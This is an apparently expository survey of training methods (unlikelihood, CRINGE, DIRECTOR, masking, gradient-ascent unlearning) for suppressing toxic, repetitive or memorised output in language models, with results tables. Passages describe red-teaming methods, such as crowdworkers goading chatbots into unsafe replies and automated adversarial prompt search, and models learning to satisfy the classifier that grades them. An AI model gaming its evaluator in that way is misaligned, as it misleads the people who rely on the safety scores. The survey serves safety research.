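| 10 | 11.9 | .201 | 45.9% |
| 100 | 12.5 | .190 | 43.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | .174 | 39.9% |

F1 measures how far a reply's words overlap with those of a person's actual reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. As α rose, the model's vocabulary moved steadily towards the human pattern and its predictions got worse. At α = 1,000, the model used frequent words at almost exactly the human rate, but its perplexity was 26% higher than the ordinary model's and its F1 was 13% lower. Li and colleagues describe this decline as small, which seems to understate it.

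People who compared whole conversations were asked which chatbot they would prefer to talk to at length. They significantly preferred the models with α at 10 and 100 to the ordinary one, but had no significant preference for the model with α at 1. They had no significant preference for the strongest setting, 1,000, either, although its word frequencies were the closest to human ones.

The penalty's effective weight is α multiplied by the scale β, which is tiny here. If a word makes up 5% of the model's output and 4% of human text, β is about 0.011, so an α of 1,000 gives the penalty on that word an effective weight of about 11. For a labelled bad reply, where β is 1, the same α would be about 90 times stronger. The values in the table are therefore no guide to the right α for toxic replies, but they do show that a high enough weight can damage a model, even when the loss is used alongside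 ordinary training.

A similar trade-off appeared when Li and colleagues penalised copying in Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker can draw on encyclopedia text. The ordinary model copied 46.7% of its phrases from the preceding text. The higher of two α values reduced this to 16.0%, but F1 fell from .361 to .312 and repetition within the model's own replies rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Lowering the probability of some outputs raises the probability of others, and in this case some of the increase went to repetition.

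### Faults that belong to no single token

A program can find the exact words that make a text repetitive. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) pointed out in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* that other faults are harder to locate. They used the example of toxicity, for which a classifier gives a whole text one score without identifying the tokens to penalise.

Lagutin and colleagues proposed adding reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the whole text. The model writes a batch of continuations, and each one gets a reward, minus the batch average. The update raises the log-probability of every token in a text that scored above average and lowers it for every token in a text that scored below. Negative training also lowers log-probabilities, but here the amount depends on how far below average the text scored. They alternated these steps with likelihood training and sequence-level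 unlikelihood.

They tested this only on repetition, with a reward of one minus the share of duplicate four-word sequences. When they trained a small GPT-2 model with just sequence-level unlikelihood and ordinary training, repetition under greedy decoding averaged 5.6% over five runs. It fell to 0.9% or less when they added the reward, and perplexity stayed about the same. They also tried giving each token its own reward, but this worked less well than a single reward for the whole text.

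Like Li and colleagues, Lagutin and colleagues penalize the whole text, but their reward can be lower for a vicious reply than for a mildly toxic one if the classifier can tell them apart. They left the experiment on toxicity for future work.

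## How well did unlikelihood work on toxic text?

By the end of 2019, the unlikelihood loss could penalise any reply labelled as bad. To use it against toxicity, a developer needed a large set of toxic replies, each with the conversation that led to it. Xu and colleagues collected such a set at Facebook in 2020 but did not try the loss on it. They tried filtering, control tokens, replacement and banning listed words during decoding instead. They cite Welleck and colleagues only on how often chatbots copy their input and how poorly perplexity reflects the quality of generated text.

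The six researchers do not explain the omission, which is odd because three of them (Margaret Li, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston) had worked on *Don't Say That!* a year earlier. Other groups may have tried unlikelihood on toxic replies in 2020 or 2021. A direct test from the same laboratory followed in November 2022.

### What the other methods could do in 2020

Filtering worked moderately well. Xu and colleagues trained chatbots with 400 million parameters on Reddit and ran a safety classifier over the chatbots' replies. Without filtering, the classifier flagged 15.9% of them. Dropping every exchange in which it flagged either the message or the reply removed 30% of the data and lowered this to 5.8%. Dropping everything by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged removed 70% of the data but lowered it only to 11.1%, probably because many people who are usually polite online still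 write something toxic now and then.

Crude filters can also harm a model's general ability. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) compares a banned-word filter with one that uses a language model to find documents related to hostile trigger phrases. The word filter lowered the maximum toxicity score from 0.93 to 0.88, but accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 68.0% to 62.2%. The language-model filter, using all the trigger phrases, lowered the toxicity score to 0.78 and accuracy only to 67.5%.

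Banning words during decoding did little to reduce offensive replies. On Reddit messages, the classifier flagged 10.0% of replies from a larger BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. With two lists of banned words, the classifier still flagged 9.1% and 7.9%, because the chatbot could write offensive replies using only permitted words.

Replacement seemed to work much better. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot to answer unsafe messages by changing the subject, as in "How about we talk about Cheetos?", and the share of flagged replies fell to 0.9%. Another version, trained to do this from the start, reached 0.1% by changing the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit messages.

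The ranking changed when people judged the replies. On 180 conversations in which a human had tried to provoke a chatbot, judges accepted 55.0% of replies from the ordinary BlenderBot, 75.6% from the fine-tuned version and 68.3% from the version trained from the start. The best separate safety classifier, screening both sides of the conversation, raised BlenderBot's acceptance rate to 94.4%.

### How people provoked 10,000 unsafe replies

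Those 180 conversations came from the set of labelled replies, which Xu and colleagues called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. They paid crowdworkers to hold 14-message conversations with a chatbot and goad it into saying something unsafe. The workers marked each of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The collection has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from chatbots. That gives roughly 10,000 unsafe replies, each with the conversation that led up to it.

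At first, many workers swore at the chatbot. Existing classifiers could detect swearing, so Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest asking open questions about sensitive topics. The workers then wrote fewer offensive messages but got more unsafe replies. Over the whole collection, chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

Many of the bad replies contain no offensive words. When one worker wrote that women belong in the home, the ordinary BlenderBot replied "They sure do." A list of malicious sentences would not include this reply, or "yes, exactly" after a racist remark, but the unlikelihood loss can penalise either one as a response to a particular message.

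Safety classifiers trained on older collections were poor at detecting such replies. Their best score for finding unsafe messages in the new conversations was 61.5 out of 100. This score combines how many unsafe messages a classifier finds with how often its warnings are correct. Training on the new data raised it to 80.8. People also disagreed about which messages were offensive. In a separate exercise that sorted the messages by type, agreement on whether a message was offensive at all was 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

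### Unlikelihood against its rivals in 2022

Two papers from Meta (formerly Facebook) used labelled bad replies to change how a chatbot writes. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) gave the language model a second output. The first output is the usual probability of each next word, and the second estimates the probability that the reply would be acceptable if that word came next. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word and rescales the products to add up to one.

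If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.3 and "expert" 0.2, and the second output's scores for them are 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.18, so "expert" becomes six times as likely as "idiot". A setting γ (gamma) controls how much the second output counts. The bad examples train only the second output and the layers that both outputs share, so this method never directly penalises the language model's own probability for a word.

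Arora and colleagues did not include unlikelihood in their safety comparison. Adolphs and colleagues repeated the comparison a few months later and added unlikelihood and their own method, CRINGE. They took a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot already trained on Reddit and fine-tuned it on good and bad examples from three sources: a large set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, an earlier collection of offensive messages, and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

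The test prompts were toxic Wikipedia comments, and a classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, provided a second check on the replies. F1, the word overlap with real people's replies, was measured on ordinary conversations and is shown here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Safe replies, main classifier | Safe replies, Perspective | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
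| No safety training | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| Sigmoid | 94.7% | 97.0% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

Unlikelihood training cut the share of unsafe replies from 40.6% to 13.3%, and F1 rose slightly. It also did much better than reranking, in which the chatbot writes several replies and a separate classifier chooses among them. But with the same training examples, one round of CRINGE left only 5.5% of replies unsafe, and DIRECTOR left 4.8%. Perspective flagged fewer of the untrained chatbot's replies, but unlikelihood still did worse than CRINGE and DIRECTOR on this measure.

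CRINGE's lead over unlikelihood was larger for toxicity than for other faults. One round of CRINGE beat unlikelihood by 7.8 percentage points on safety, and by 3.0 points in a similar test on contradictions. In a third experiment, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from general conversations, the two methods had almost the same F1 scores, 17.8 and 17.5.

The comparison does not include a chatbot trained only on the good examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Li and colleagues' contradiction experiment also lacks this baseline.

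### Why CRINGE gives the model an alternative

CRINGE penalises the bad word by comparing it with another word that could have come next. The annotators have marked a bad reply but have not written a better one, so the training program has to find the alternative itself. It takes the model's five most probable words other than the bad one and picks one at random, favouring the more probable. If s⁻ is the logit of the bad word and s⁺ the logit of the alternative, the loss is

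log(1 + exp(s⁻ - s⁺))

The loss becomes small once the alternative's logit is well above the bad word's. In the "So long and thanks for" example, suppose the annotators marked a reply that continued with "your" (logit 0.1), and the program picks "all" (logit 1.2) as the alternative. The loss is log(1 + exp(-1.1)), or about 0.29. Reducing it pushes the logit of "all" up and that of "your" down by equal amounts, with no direct effect on any other word's logit.

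Adolphs and colleagues took the idea from Jiang and colleagues' method for reducing repetition, published earlier in 2022. Jiang and colleagues argued that unlikelihood training can make undesired words more probable. Adolphs and colleagues repeat the claim without explaining it, but a plausible reason is that probability removed from one word has to go to others. If training makes "idiot" less probable after "you absolute", some of that probability may go to "moron", which the annotators never marked because the chatbot didn't say it.

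The results for the sigmoid method fit this explanation. The method gives each word its own probability between 0 and 1, and these need not add up to 1. The penalty on a bad word is still -log(1 - p), as in unlikelihood, but making "idiot" less probable no longer automatically makes "moron" more probable. This version produced 94.7% safe replies, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary version. It is not a clean test, though, because the sigmoid method also lowers the probabilities of words that nobody labelled.

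CRINGE does not remove the problem either. It takes the alternative word from the model's own top five predictions, and after an abusive message, a chatbot trained on Reddit may well have several insults among them. Training could then make "moron" more likely while making "idiot" less likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is already good enough to offer reasonable alternatives.

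In the repeated version of CRINGE, the chatbot writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them, and the chatbot trains again on the enlarged set. This raised the share of safe replies from 94.5% to 99.9%. Welleck and colleagues had already used unlikelihood on a model's own output to reduce repetition, so the same procedure might also have helped the unlikelihood chatbot. Adolphs and colleagues do not report testing this, so one round of CRINGE is the fairer comparison.

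### When people judged the same kind of replies

The 99.9% figure has another weakness, because the classifier that labelled the chatbot's new replies during training was also the main one used to test it. Xu and colleagues warned in 2020 that a chatbot will appear perfect if the same classifier screens its replies and then evaluates them. Repeated CRINGE training doesn't screen replies in use, but it teaches the chatbot to write what the classifier accepts, including any toxic replies the classifier misses. Perspective also gave 99.9%, so the chatbot hadn't just learned the first classifier's quirks, but both classifiers could still miss the same toxic replies.

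Arora and colleagues had human judges check some of the replies to toxic Wikipedia comments. Out of 150 replies from each model, the judges considered 107 (71%) from DIRECTOR safe and 54 (36%) from the ordinary chatbot. On the full set of test prompts, the classifier had passed 90.3% of replies from DIRECTOR and 60.7% from the ordinary chatbot. The judges and the classifier agreed about which chatbot was safer, but the judges rejected a much larger share of replies from both.

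Adolphs and colleagues report no such check for unlikelihood. If their classifier was about as lenient with the unlikelihood chatbot as Arora and colleagues' was with these two, people would accept roughly two-thirds of the unlikelihood chatbot's replies instead of 86.7%. This is only a guess, since the gap between human and classifier judgments may differ between methods.

A reply can be safe but still bad. In an example from Adolphs and colleagues, the CRINGE chatbot answers an obscene message by saying it is sorry the user feels that way, then asks "Do you have any pets?" and mentions its cat. That reply contains nothing for a classifier to flag. F1 doesn't detect the problem either, because it is measured on ordinary conversations, where the chatbot is less likely to change the subject. In Arora and colleagues' study, judges compared the replies and also rated their safety. They preferred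 DIRECTOR's reply in 67 cases and the ordinary chatbot's in 17, and called the other 66 a tie.

### Penalising toxic sentences from the start of training

All of these chatbots first learned from Reddit and then had to unlearn some of what they had learned. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether it would be better to train against toxicity from the start. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of general text. Before training, they scored every sentence for toxicity with a classifier called Detoxify.

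The unlikelihood version applied ordinary likelihood training to sentences below a chosen level of toxicity and the unlikelihood penalty to every token in the other sentences. The filtering version left out documents whose sentences were too toxic on average. Conditional training, the control-token method, put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence. Two other methods, both from reinforcement learning, gave more weight to less toxic sentences, but neither reduced toxicity much.

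Each model first generated text without a prompt. Detoxify scored the ordinary model's text at an average toxicity of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conditional training lowered this to 0.0011. Unlikelihood also reduced toxicity significantly, but less than conditional training or filtering did.

Unlikelihood did much better when the researchers tried to provoke the models. They had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, write prompts likely to produce offensive text. In each round, the program measured how toxic the target model's responses were, favoured the most effective prompts as examples, and asked InstructGPT for 20 more. After ten rounds, the unlikelihood model's responses were the least toxic by a wide margin. This surprised Korbak and colleagues, so they checked the result on a fixed set of difficult prompts, and it held.

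The unlikelihood model also had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, an ordinary language test in which the model has to guess the last word of a passage. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training on this test. When Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the models to classify text, conditional training again came closest to the ordinary model, with filtering second.

These two results may be connected. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use the preceding passage, and a model that uses its context badly would also be harder to push into toxic text with a cleverly written prompt. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation. The unlikelihood model's text was about as varied as the ordinary model's and only slightly more repetitive, which is some evidence against a general breakdown.

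Unlikelihood training gave quite different results on personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The trained model matched the ordinary model's accuracy on LAMBADA, but it produced only slightly less personal information and was the easiest of all the models to provoke into producing it. In a third task, which penalised Python code that broke a style guide, unlikelihood improved the style only slightly and still led to the worst scores on programming problems. This result does not fit the simple trade-off between suppressing text and keeping general ability that the other two tasks suggest.

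The Detoxify classifier both labelled the training sentences and scored the output, so these models too could have learned to score well on that one classifier. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods, because every method used the same labels. Even so, all of the models became more toxic as the search for provocative prompts went on, and the increase showed no sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

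Korbak and colleagues also tested whether conditional training works as well when it starts late. They took models trained normally on the first 50% or 90% of the text and switched to conditional training, with toxicity labels, for the rest. Neither matched a model that had used conditional training throughout. The researchers describe the usual practice as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it, and conclude that it is better not to learn it in the first place.

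### Penalise toxic text, or just ignore it?

Filtering toxic text out of training data leaves a model poorly prepared to recognise abuse, which it must do to moderate comments or respond to a hostile user. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* by keeping toxic sentences in the training text and changing only the loss on them.

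One version, called masking, sets the loss on toxic sentences to zero. Suppose a comment reads "You're an idiot. Please check the rules before posting." The model isn't trained to predict the first sentence, but it is trained to predict the second with the insult still in its context, so it can learn how people respond to insults without learning to produce them. The other version applies the unlikelihood loss to the first sentence instead.

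Wang and colleagues took OLMo, an openly available model with a billion parameters, shortly before the end of its training. Its makers had filtered most toxic text out of its training data. The researchers then ran the last 4 billion tokens of training, mixing in about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit comments and the text around them. A classifier rated 97 million of those tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. Masking removed the loss on the possibly toxic and definitely toxic tokens. Unlikelihood penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones had slightly harmed the model.

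That adjustment points to a practical difference between the two methods. If the classifier mistakes a harmless sentence for a toxic one, masking just loses a training example, but unlikelihood trains the model to make that sentence less likely.

For the main test, the researchers used Perspective to score the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. To measure understanding of toxicity, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state and checked how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones. Ordinary training on the toxic comments improved understanding but made the model's output much more toxic. Masking and unlikelihood both gave better understanding than ordinary training on the same text, with far less toxic output. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve understanding. The original OLMo produced the least toxic text but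 was the worst at recognising toxicity.

All the versions had about the same perplexity on general text, between 10.82 and 10.83. On harmless Reddit comments they differed:

| Training on the toxic text | Perplexity on harmless Reddit comments |
|---|---|
| None (original OLMo) | 18.78 |
| Ordinary likelihood | 17.41 |
| Masking | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

The most informative comparison is between the last row and ordinary likelihood training, because those two models differed only in how they treated the definitely toxic sentences. Penalising these sentences raised perplexity by about 3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's writing style in general, including harmless text. The penalty may therefore also make a chatbot sound less casual.

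They also tried the two losses on names, using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They wanted a model that could answer questions about an author without naming the author. After ordinary fine-tuning, 34.3% of answers contained a name. Masking the loss on names reduced this to 4.1% and unlikelihood reduced it to 1.5%, so most of the reduction did not require a penalty. The two models answered about the same share of questions fully correctly (20.8% with masking and 22.3% with unlikelihood), compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

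However, TOFU's facts were new to the model, and OLMo had seen little toxic text before the experiment. Masking avoids teaching a model something new, but it doesn't directly train a chatbot to stop using insults it has already learned, as the chatbot in Adolphs and colleagues' test had. Stopping those insults requires some form of penalty or replacement.

### Why the reported costs differ so much

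Unlikelihood made output less toxic in all three studies, but the damage to the model's general language ability ranged from nothing measurable to near-failure on a basic language test. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured damage. In Adolphs and colleagues' safety test, the F1 scores all lie between 15.3 and 16.6 even though the methods work very differently, so F1 may not be sensitive enough to detect moderate damage. Perplexity on harmless Reddit comments is a more sensitive measure, and Wang and colleagues did find damage when they used it.

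The model's starting point also matters. Adolphs and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, began with models that already wrote fluent English, whereas Korbak and colleagues applied the penalty while their models were still learning the language. A toxic sentence such as "shut up and give me the keys" consists mostly of ordinary words in an ordinary order, so penalizing all of them can do more harm to a model that has barely learned English grammar.

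The amount of penalised text may also affect how well unlikelihood works. Wang and colleagues penalised less than 1% of the tokens in their main experiment. In a smaller one, they trained on a billion tokens in total and raised the amount of toxic Reddit data from 20 million tokens to 320 million. Masking and unlikelihood both combined good understanding with low toxicity when the amount was small, but masking did better when it was large. They ran each setting only once, so the point at which unlikelihood falls behind is uncertain.

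## How did gradient ascent become an unlearning method, and did it come from the earlier dialogue work?

An early use of gradient ascent in machine unlearning was as a baseline. In November 2019, eight months after He and Glass released negative training, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) proposed a way to make an image classifier forget some of its training pictures in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. Their method added noise to the parameters that mattered for those pictures but not for the rest. They compared it with four simpler methods, including one they called Negative Gradient, which later researchers shortened to NegGrad. It fine-tunes the classifier in the direction that increases the loss on the pictures to forget.

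### A baseline for image classifiers

One experiment used a classifier that recognised ten celebrities. When made to forget one of them entirely, the classifier unlearned with NegGrad matched one retrained without that person. Both misclassified all of the person's pictures, none of the remaining training pictures, and 18.4% of the test pictures.

When the task was to forget only 100 pictures of one celebrity, the NegGrad classifier still identified all 100 correctly, as the original had. The classifier retrained without those pictures misidentified only 15.3% of them, because it had been trained on other photographs of the same person. A longer or stronger NegGrad run would presumably have raised the error, but the method has no rule for stopping at 15.3%.

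Golatkar and colleagues also retrained each classifier on the forgotten pictures to see how fast it recovered. The NegGrad classifiers recovered very quickly, even where their error rates had looked right. The researchers concluded that the method had changed the output but left most of the information in the parameters.

### How Jang's team made a language model forget passages

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (October 2022), Jang, Yoon and colleagues applied gradient ascent to text to address privacy concerns. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and a Korean chatbot called Iruda had revealed real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost far too much, so they wanted a method that needed only a few updates.

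They worked with GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The text to forget came from a public set of 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each, all from the models' training data and all fairly easy to extract. They included emails, program code, patents and parts of books. In the main experiments Jang and colleagues picked 32 passages at random and trained the model to maximise

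-Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it), summing over every token in the passage

This is the ordinary loss, so each step is the same as the first of the two updates in negative training. Jang and colleagues had no step like the second update, which is ordinary training on good text, so only the stopping rule protected the rest of the model.

That rule uses two measurements. Memorisation accuracy is how often the model's most probable next token is correct when the model is given the true passage up to each point. Extraction likelihood is the share of ten-token sequences in the model's continuation of a passage that also occur in the real remainder, averaged over openings of different lengths. Training stops once both averages for the 32 passages are no higher than those for 10,000 passages that were not in the model's training data. For the largest model, the limits were 34.0% for memorisation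 accuracy and 5.5% for extraction likelihood.

The table shows averages over five randomly chosen sets of 32 passages. The nine tests cover reasoning and science questions. The F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, come from four dialogue collections.

| Model size | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Accuracy on nine tests | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
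| 1.3 billion | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model forgot the passages with little measurable loss in performance. The smallest lost nearly three-quarters of its dialogue score, and the middle one lost a quarter, though its test accuracy hardly changed. Multiple-choice tests can evidently miss damage that appears when a model generates text. Perplexity on ordinary text also rose after unlearning, which Jang and colleagues attribute to gradient ascent flattening the probabilities without much changing which token is most likely.

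Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The smallest model began with 37.6% accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word. After unlearning, its accuracy was 42.3%, 17.1%, 45.6%, 2.6% or 44.5%, depending on which 32 passages it was trained to forget. Jang and colleagues report that unlearning sometimes improves a model, by up to 10 percentage points on LAMBADA, but those gains come from the best individual runs.

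Forgetting more text at once was harder. With 128 passages, the largest model's average on the nine tests fell from 52.3% to below 40% in two of the five runs. When Jang and colleagues split the 128 passages into four groups and unlearned one group at a time, there was almost no loss, and the later groups took only one or two passes. They suggest that the passages may be similar enough for forgetting one group to help with the next. The loss also depended on the kind of text. After ten passes over eight passages, the middle model lost 0.4 points on the tests with company emails and 4.5 points with patent texts.

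### Ascent on toxic comments

Two months later, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used gradient ascent on toxic text, again as a baseline. The paper's own method fine-tunes a model on toxic comments and records the change in each parameter. Together, these changes are called a task vector. The method then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction, by an amount chosen on separate validation data.

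They used GPT-2 Large and online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale. They fine-tuned the ascent baseline on the same comments with the sign of the loss reversed. They generated 1,000 texts from each model, scored them with the Detoxify classifier, and measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Perplexity | Toxic texts | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
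| Original GPT-2 Large | 16.4 | 4.8% | 0.06 |
| Task vector subtracted | 16.9 | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| Random change of the same size | 16.4 | 4.8% | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 17.2 | 1.8% | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 16.6 | 57% | 0.56 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | over 10 billion | 0.0% | 0.45 |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave all of them equal probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. After gradient ascent, the model's perplexity was far higher than that, so it must have been giving the words of ordinary English almost no probability and putting nearly all its probability on other tokens.

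After gradient ascent, 0.0% of the model's texts counted as toxic, but their average toxicity score was more than seven times the original model's. Most likely, the output was gibberish and the classifier gave it middling scores, just below the toxicity threshold. The 0.0% is therefore not evidence that the model had become polite.

The comparison probably put gradient ascent at a disadvantage. In a parallel experiment on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues ran ascent with the same settings as ordinary fine-tuning and no stopping rule, but chose the size of the task vector so that the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on a control test. If they treated the text models the same way, the table compares a task vector scaled to limit damage with unrestricted gradient ascent, and doesn't show how well a restricted version of ascent would have worked on toxicity.

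The row for non-toxic comments shows the effect of training on good examples alone, a comparison the dialogue experiments lacked. This training cut toxic output from 4.8% to 1.8%, which is well over half of the reduction the task vector achieved.

The task vector's success may not extend to larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors could not greatly reduce the toxicity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) also aims to raise the loss on toxic text, in this case comments from the forum 4chan, but does so by cutting selected connections inside a small GPT-2.

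### Yao's three terms

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent as their main method for stopping harmful replies. They wanted the model's answer to a harmful prompt to differ as much as possible from the recorded harmful reply, and its answers to normal prompts to stay the same. They state that they were not trying to reproduce a retrained model.

Each update combines three losses:

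θ ← θ - ε₁ ∇L(forget) - ε₂ ∇L(random) - ε₃ ∇L(normal)

The weights ε (epsilon) set how much each one counts.

- L(forget) is log P(harmful reply | harmful prompt), so reducing it is gradient ascent on the ordinary loss. Only the tokens of the reply count, because including the prompt made the method much less effective.
- L(random) is the ordinary loss on an unrelated reply to the same harmful prompt. If the prompt asks how to hurt people, the model might learn to answer with a fact about geography. Yao and colleagues call this random mismatch.
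- L(normal) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on normal questions and answers have moved from those of the original model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.

Negative training also had a term to preserve ordinary behaviour, but that term was plain likelihood training on real dialogue. Yao and colleagues tried the same kind of training on normal data and found that it did not preserve performance well. The normal data also had to be in the same format as the harmful data. If one was questions and answers and the other was prose from books, the model could learn to respond to the format instead of the content.

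Random mismatch resembles the replacement method that Xu and colleagues had tested on BlenderBot. Yao and colleagues did not test mismatch without ascent, so their results don't show how much ascent adds to it.

The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with harmful answers, and the normal ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The three models were OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, OPT with 2.7 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. Training lasted 1,000 batches of one or two examples each.

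In an early trial with the first loss alone, the loss on the harmful replies had climbed above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still answered harmful prompts with insults. This was probably because the replies used in training had become practically impossible while other harmful replies had not. The insults stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model was producing only blank space. Yao and colleagues recommend training for three to five times as many further batches after the loss jumps. He and Glass, and Jang and colleagues, instead stopped penalizing the unwanted text once it was no more likely than ordinary text.

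### Harmless replies that were mostly blank

A moderation model trained on the same PKU-SafeRLHF collection evaluated the replies to 200 harmful prompts used in training and 200 new ones. In the table, "ascent" means the first and third losses, and "ascent with mismatch" means all three. The comparison model had further ordinary training on books. Diversity and fluency are measured on the replies to the new harmful prompts. Diversity is the share of unique tokens, and fluency is based on perplexity under the original model, where lower is better. The reward is another model's rating of answers to normal questions, and higher is better.

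| Model and training | Harmful, trained prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Diversity | Fluency | Reward, normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, original | 47% | 53% | 0.804 | 2.723 | -3.599 |
| Trained on books | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0.584 | 2.753 | -5.260 |
| Ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.101 | not meaningful | -3.838 |
| Ascent with mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.818 | 1.564 | -2.982 |
| OPT 2.7B, original | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.809 | 2.742 | -3.610 |
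| Trained on books | 15% | 16% | 0.570 | 3.792 | -5.408 |
| Ascent | 1.5% | 4% | 0.271 | not meaningful | -3.281 |
| Ascent with mismatch | 3% | 4% | 0.218 | not meaningful | -2.959 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 54% | 51.5% | 0.358 | 0.796 | -3.338 |
| Trained on books | 51% | 52.5% | 0.397 | 0.820 | -2.936 |
| Ascent | 2% | 1% | 0.955 | 1.303 | -4.252 |
| Ascent with mismatch | 1% | 3% | 0.167 | not meaningful | -3.438 |

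(Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the fluency figures are probably logarithms of it.)

Gradient ascent cut the rate of harmful replies to new prompts from about half to between 1% and 7%. Yao and colleagues marked fluency as not meaningful for four of the six unlearned models because more than 80% of their text was one repeated character. Most of the replies were blank space or nonsense strings. A moderation model classifies a blank reply as harmless, so these rates are not comparable with those from the dialogue studies, whose chatbots still answered in sentences.

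Yao and colleagues argue that silence is the best anyone can expect without examples of good answers to harmful prompts, and that one harmful reply can destroy a user's trust in a way that hundreds of good ones won't repair. Silence may be acceptable to a developer who needs a quick fix, but many prompts are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. The experiments used factual questions as the normal prompts, so they give little idea of how often the model would fail to answer a sensitive but legitimate question. The third loss also used TruthfulQA questions to preserve normal behaviour during training, so the reward measures that behaviour where it was most likely to survive.

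The smallest OPT model trained with mismatch gave an encouraging result. It wrote varied text in reply to harmful prompts, and only 7% of its replies to new harmful prompts were harmful. Yao and colleagues credit mismatch with preserving the model's ability to write coherently. But the learning rate was also ten times lower than in the run without mismatch, which could by itself have kept the model more intact. On Llama 2 the learning rates were equal, but the weight on the ascent loss was 40 times higher in the run with mismatch. Because these settings also differed, the table can't show what mismatch contributes.

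In another variation on the small OPT model, Yao and colleagues replaced the random replies with a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it." On new prompts, 3% of replies were harmful, and diversity was 0.816. A refusal is more useful to a developer than blank space, although the model now has a positive example to imitate.

The same three losses also worked, by the same standard, on copyrighted text and false answers. After training on a Harry Potter novel, Llama 2 reproduced text too close to the book on 81% of attempts to extract it. Gradient ascent reduced this to zero, but the model mostly responded by repeating a single character. On misleading questions the model had not trained on, ascent reduced false answers from 45.5% to 8.5%, but the output again had very little variety.

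### The case for ascent

Yao and colleagues say they chose gradient ascent because it needs only negative examples, it takes about as much compute as fine-tuning, and large models can tolerate it.

They argue for using negative examples by comparing their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot to give answers that people prefer. RLHF needs people to write good answers, which is expensive. Harmful answers are cheaper to collect because users report them and testers can provoke more. Ascent also lowers the probability of harmful answers directly. If a model is likely to answer a question about hurting people with "Gun" or "Poison", ascent makes those words less likely without first having to make better answers more likely. The full method still needs normal questions and answers for its other two losses, so "only negative examples"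 means that nobody has to write a good answer to a harmful prompt.

Yao and colleagues report that unlearning the small OPT model took about 2% of the computing time of the full RLHF procedure. The unlearned model also gave fewer harmful replies to new prompts, 6 out of 200 (3%) compared with 15 (7.5%) for the RLHF model. With mismatch, the rate was 7%, which is one harmful reply fewer than with RLHF. The RLHF model had the highest diversity, 0.876, so it was still writing real answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning aligned the model better, but I would accept that only for a developer who is content with blank replies.

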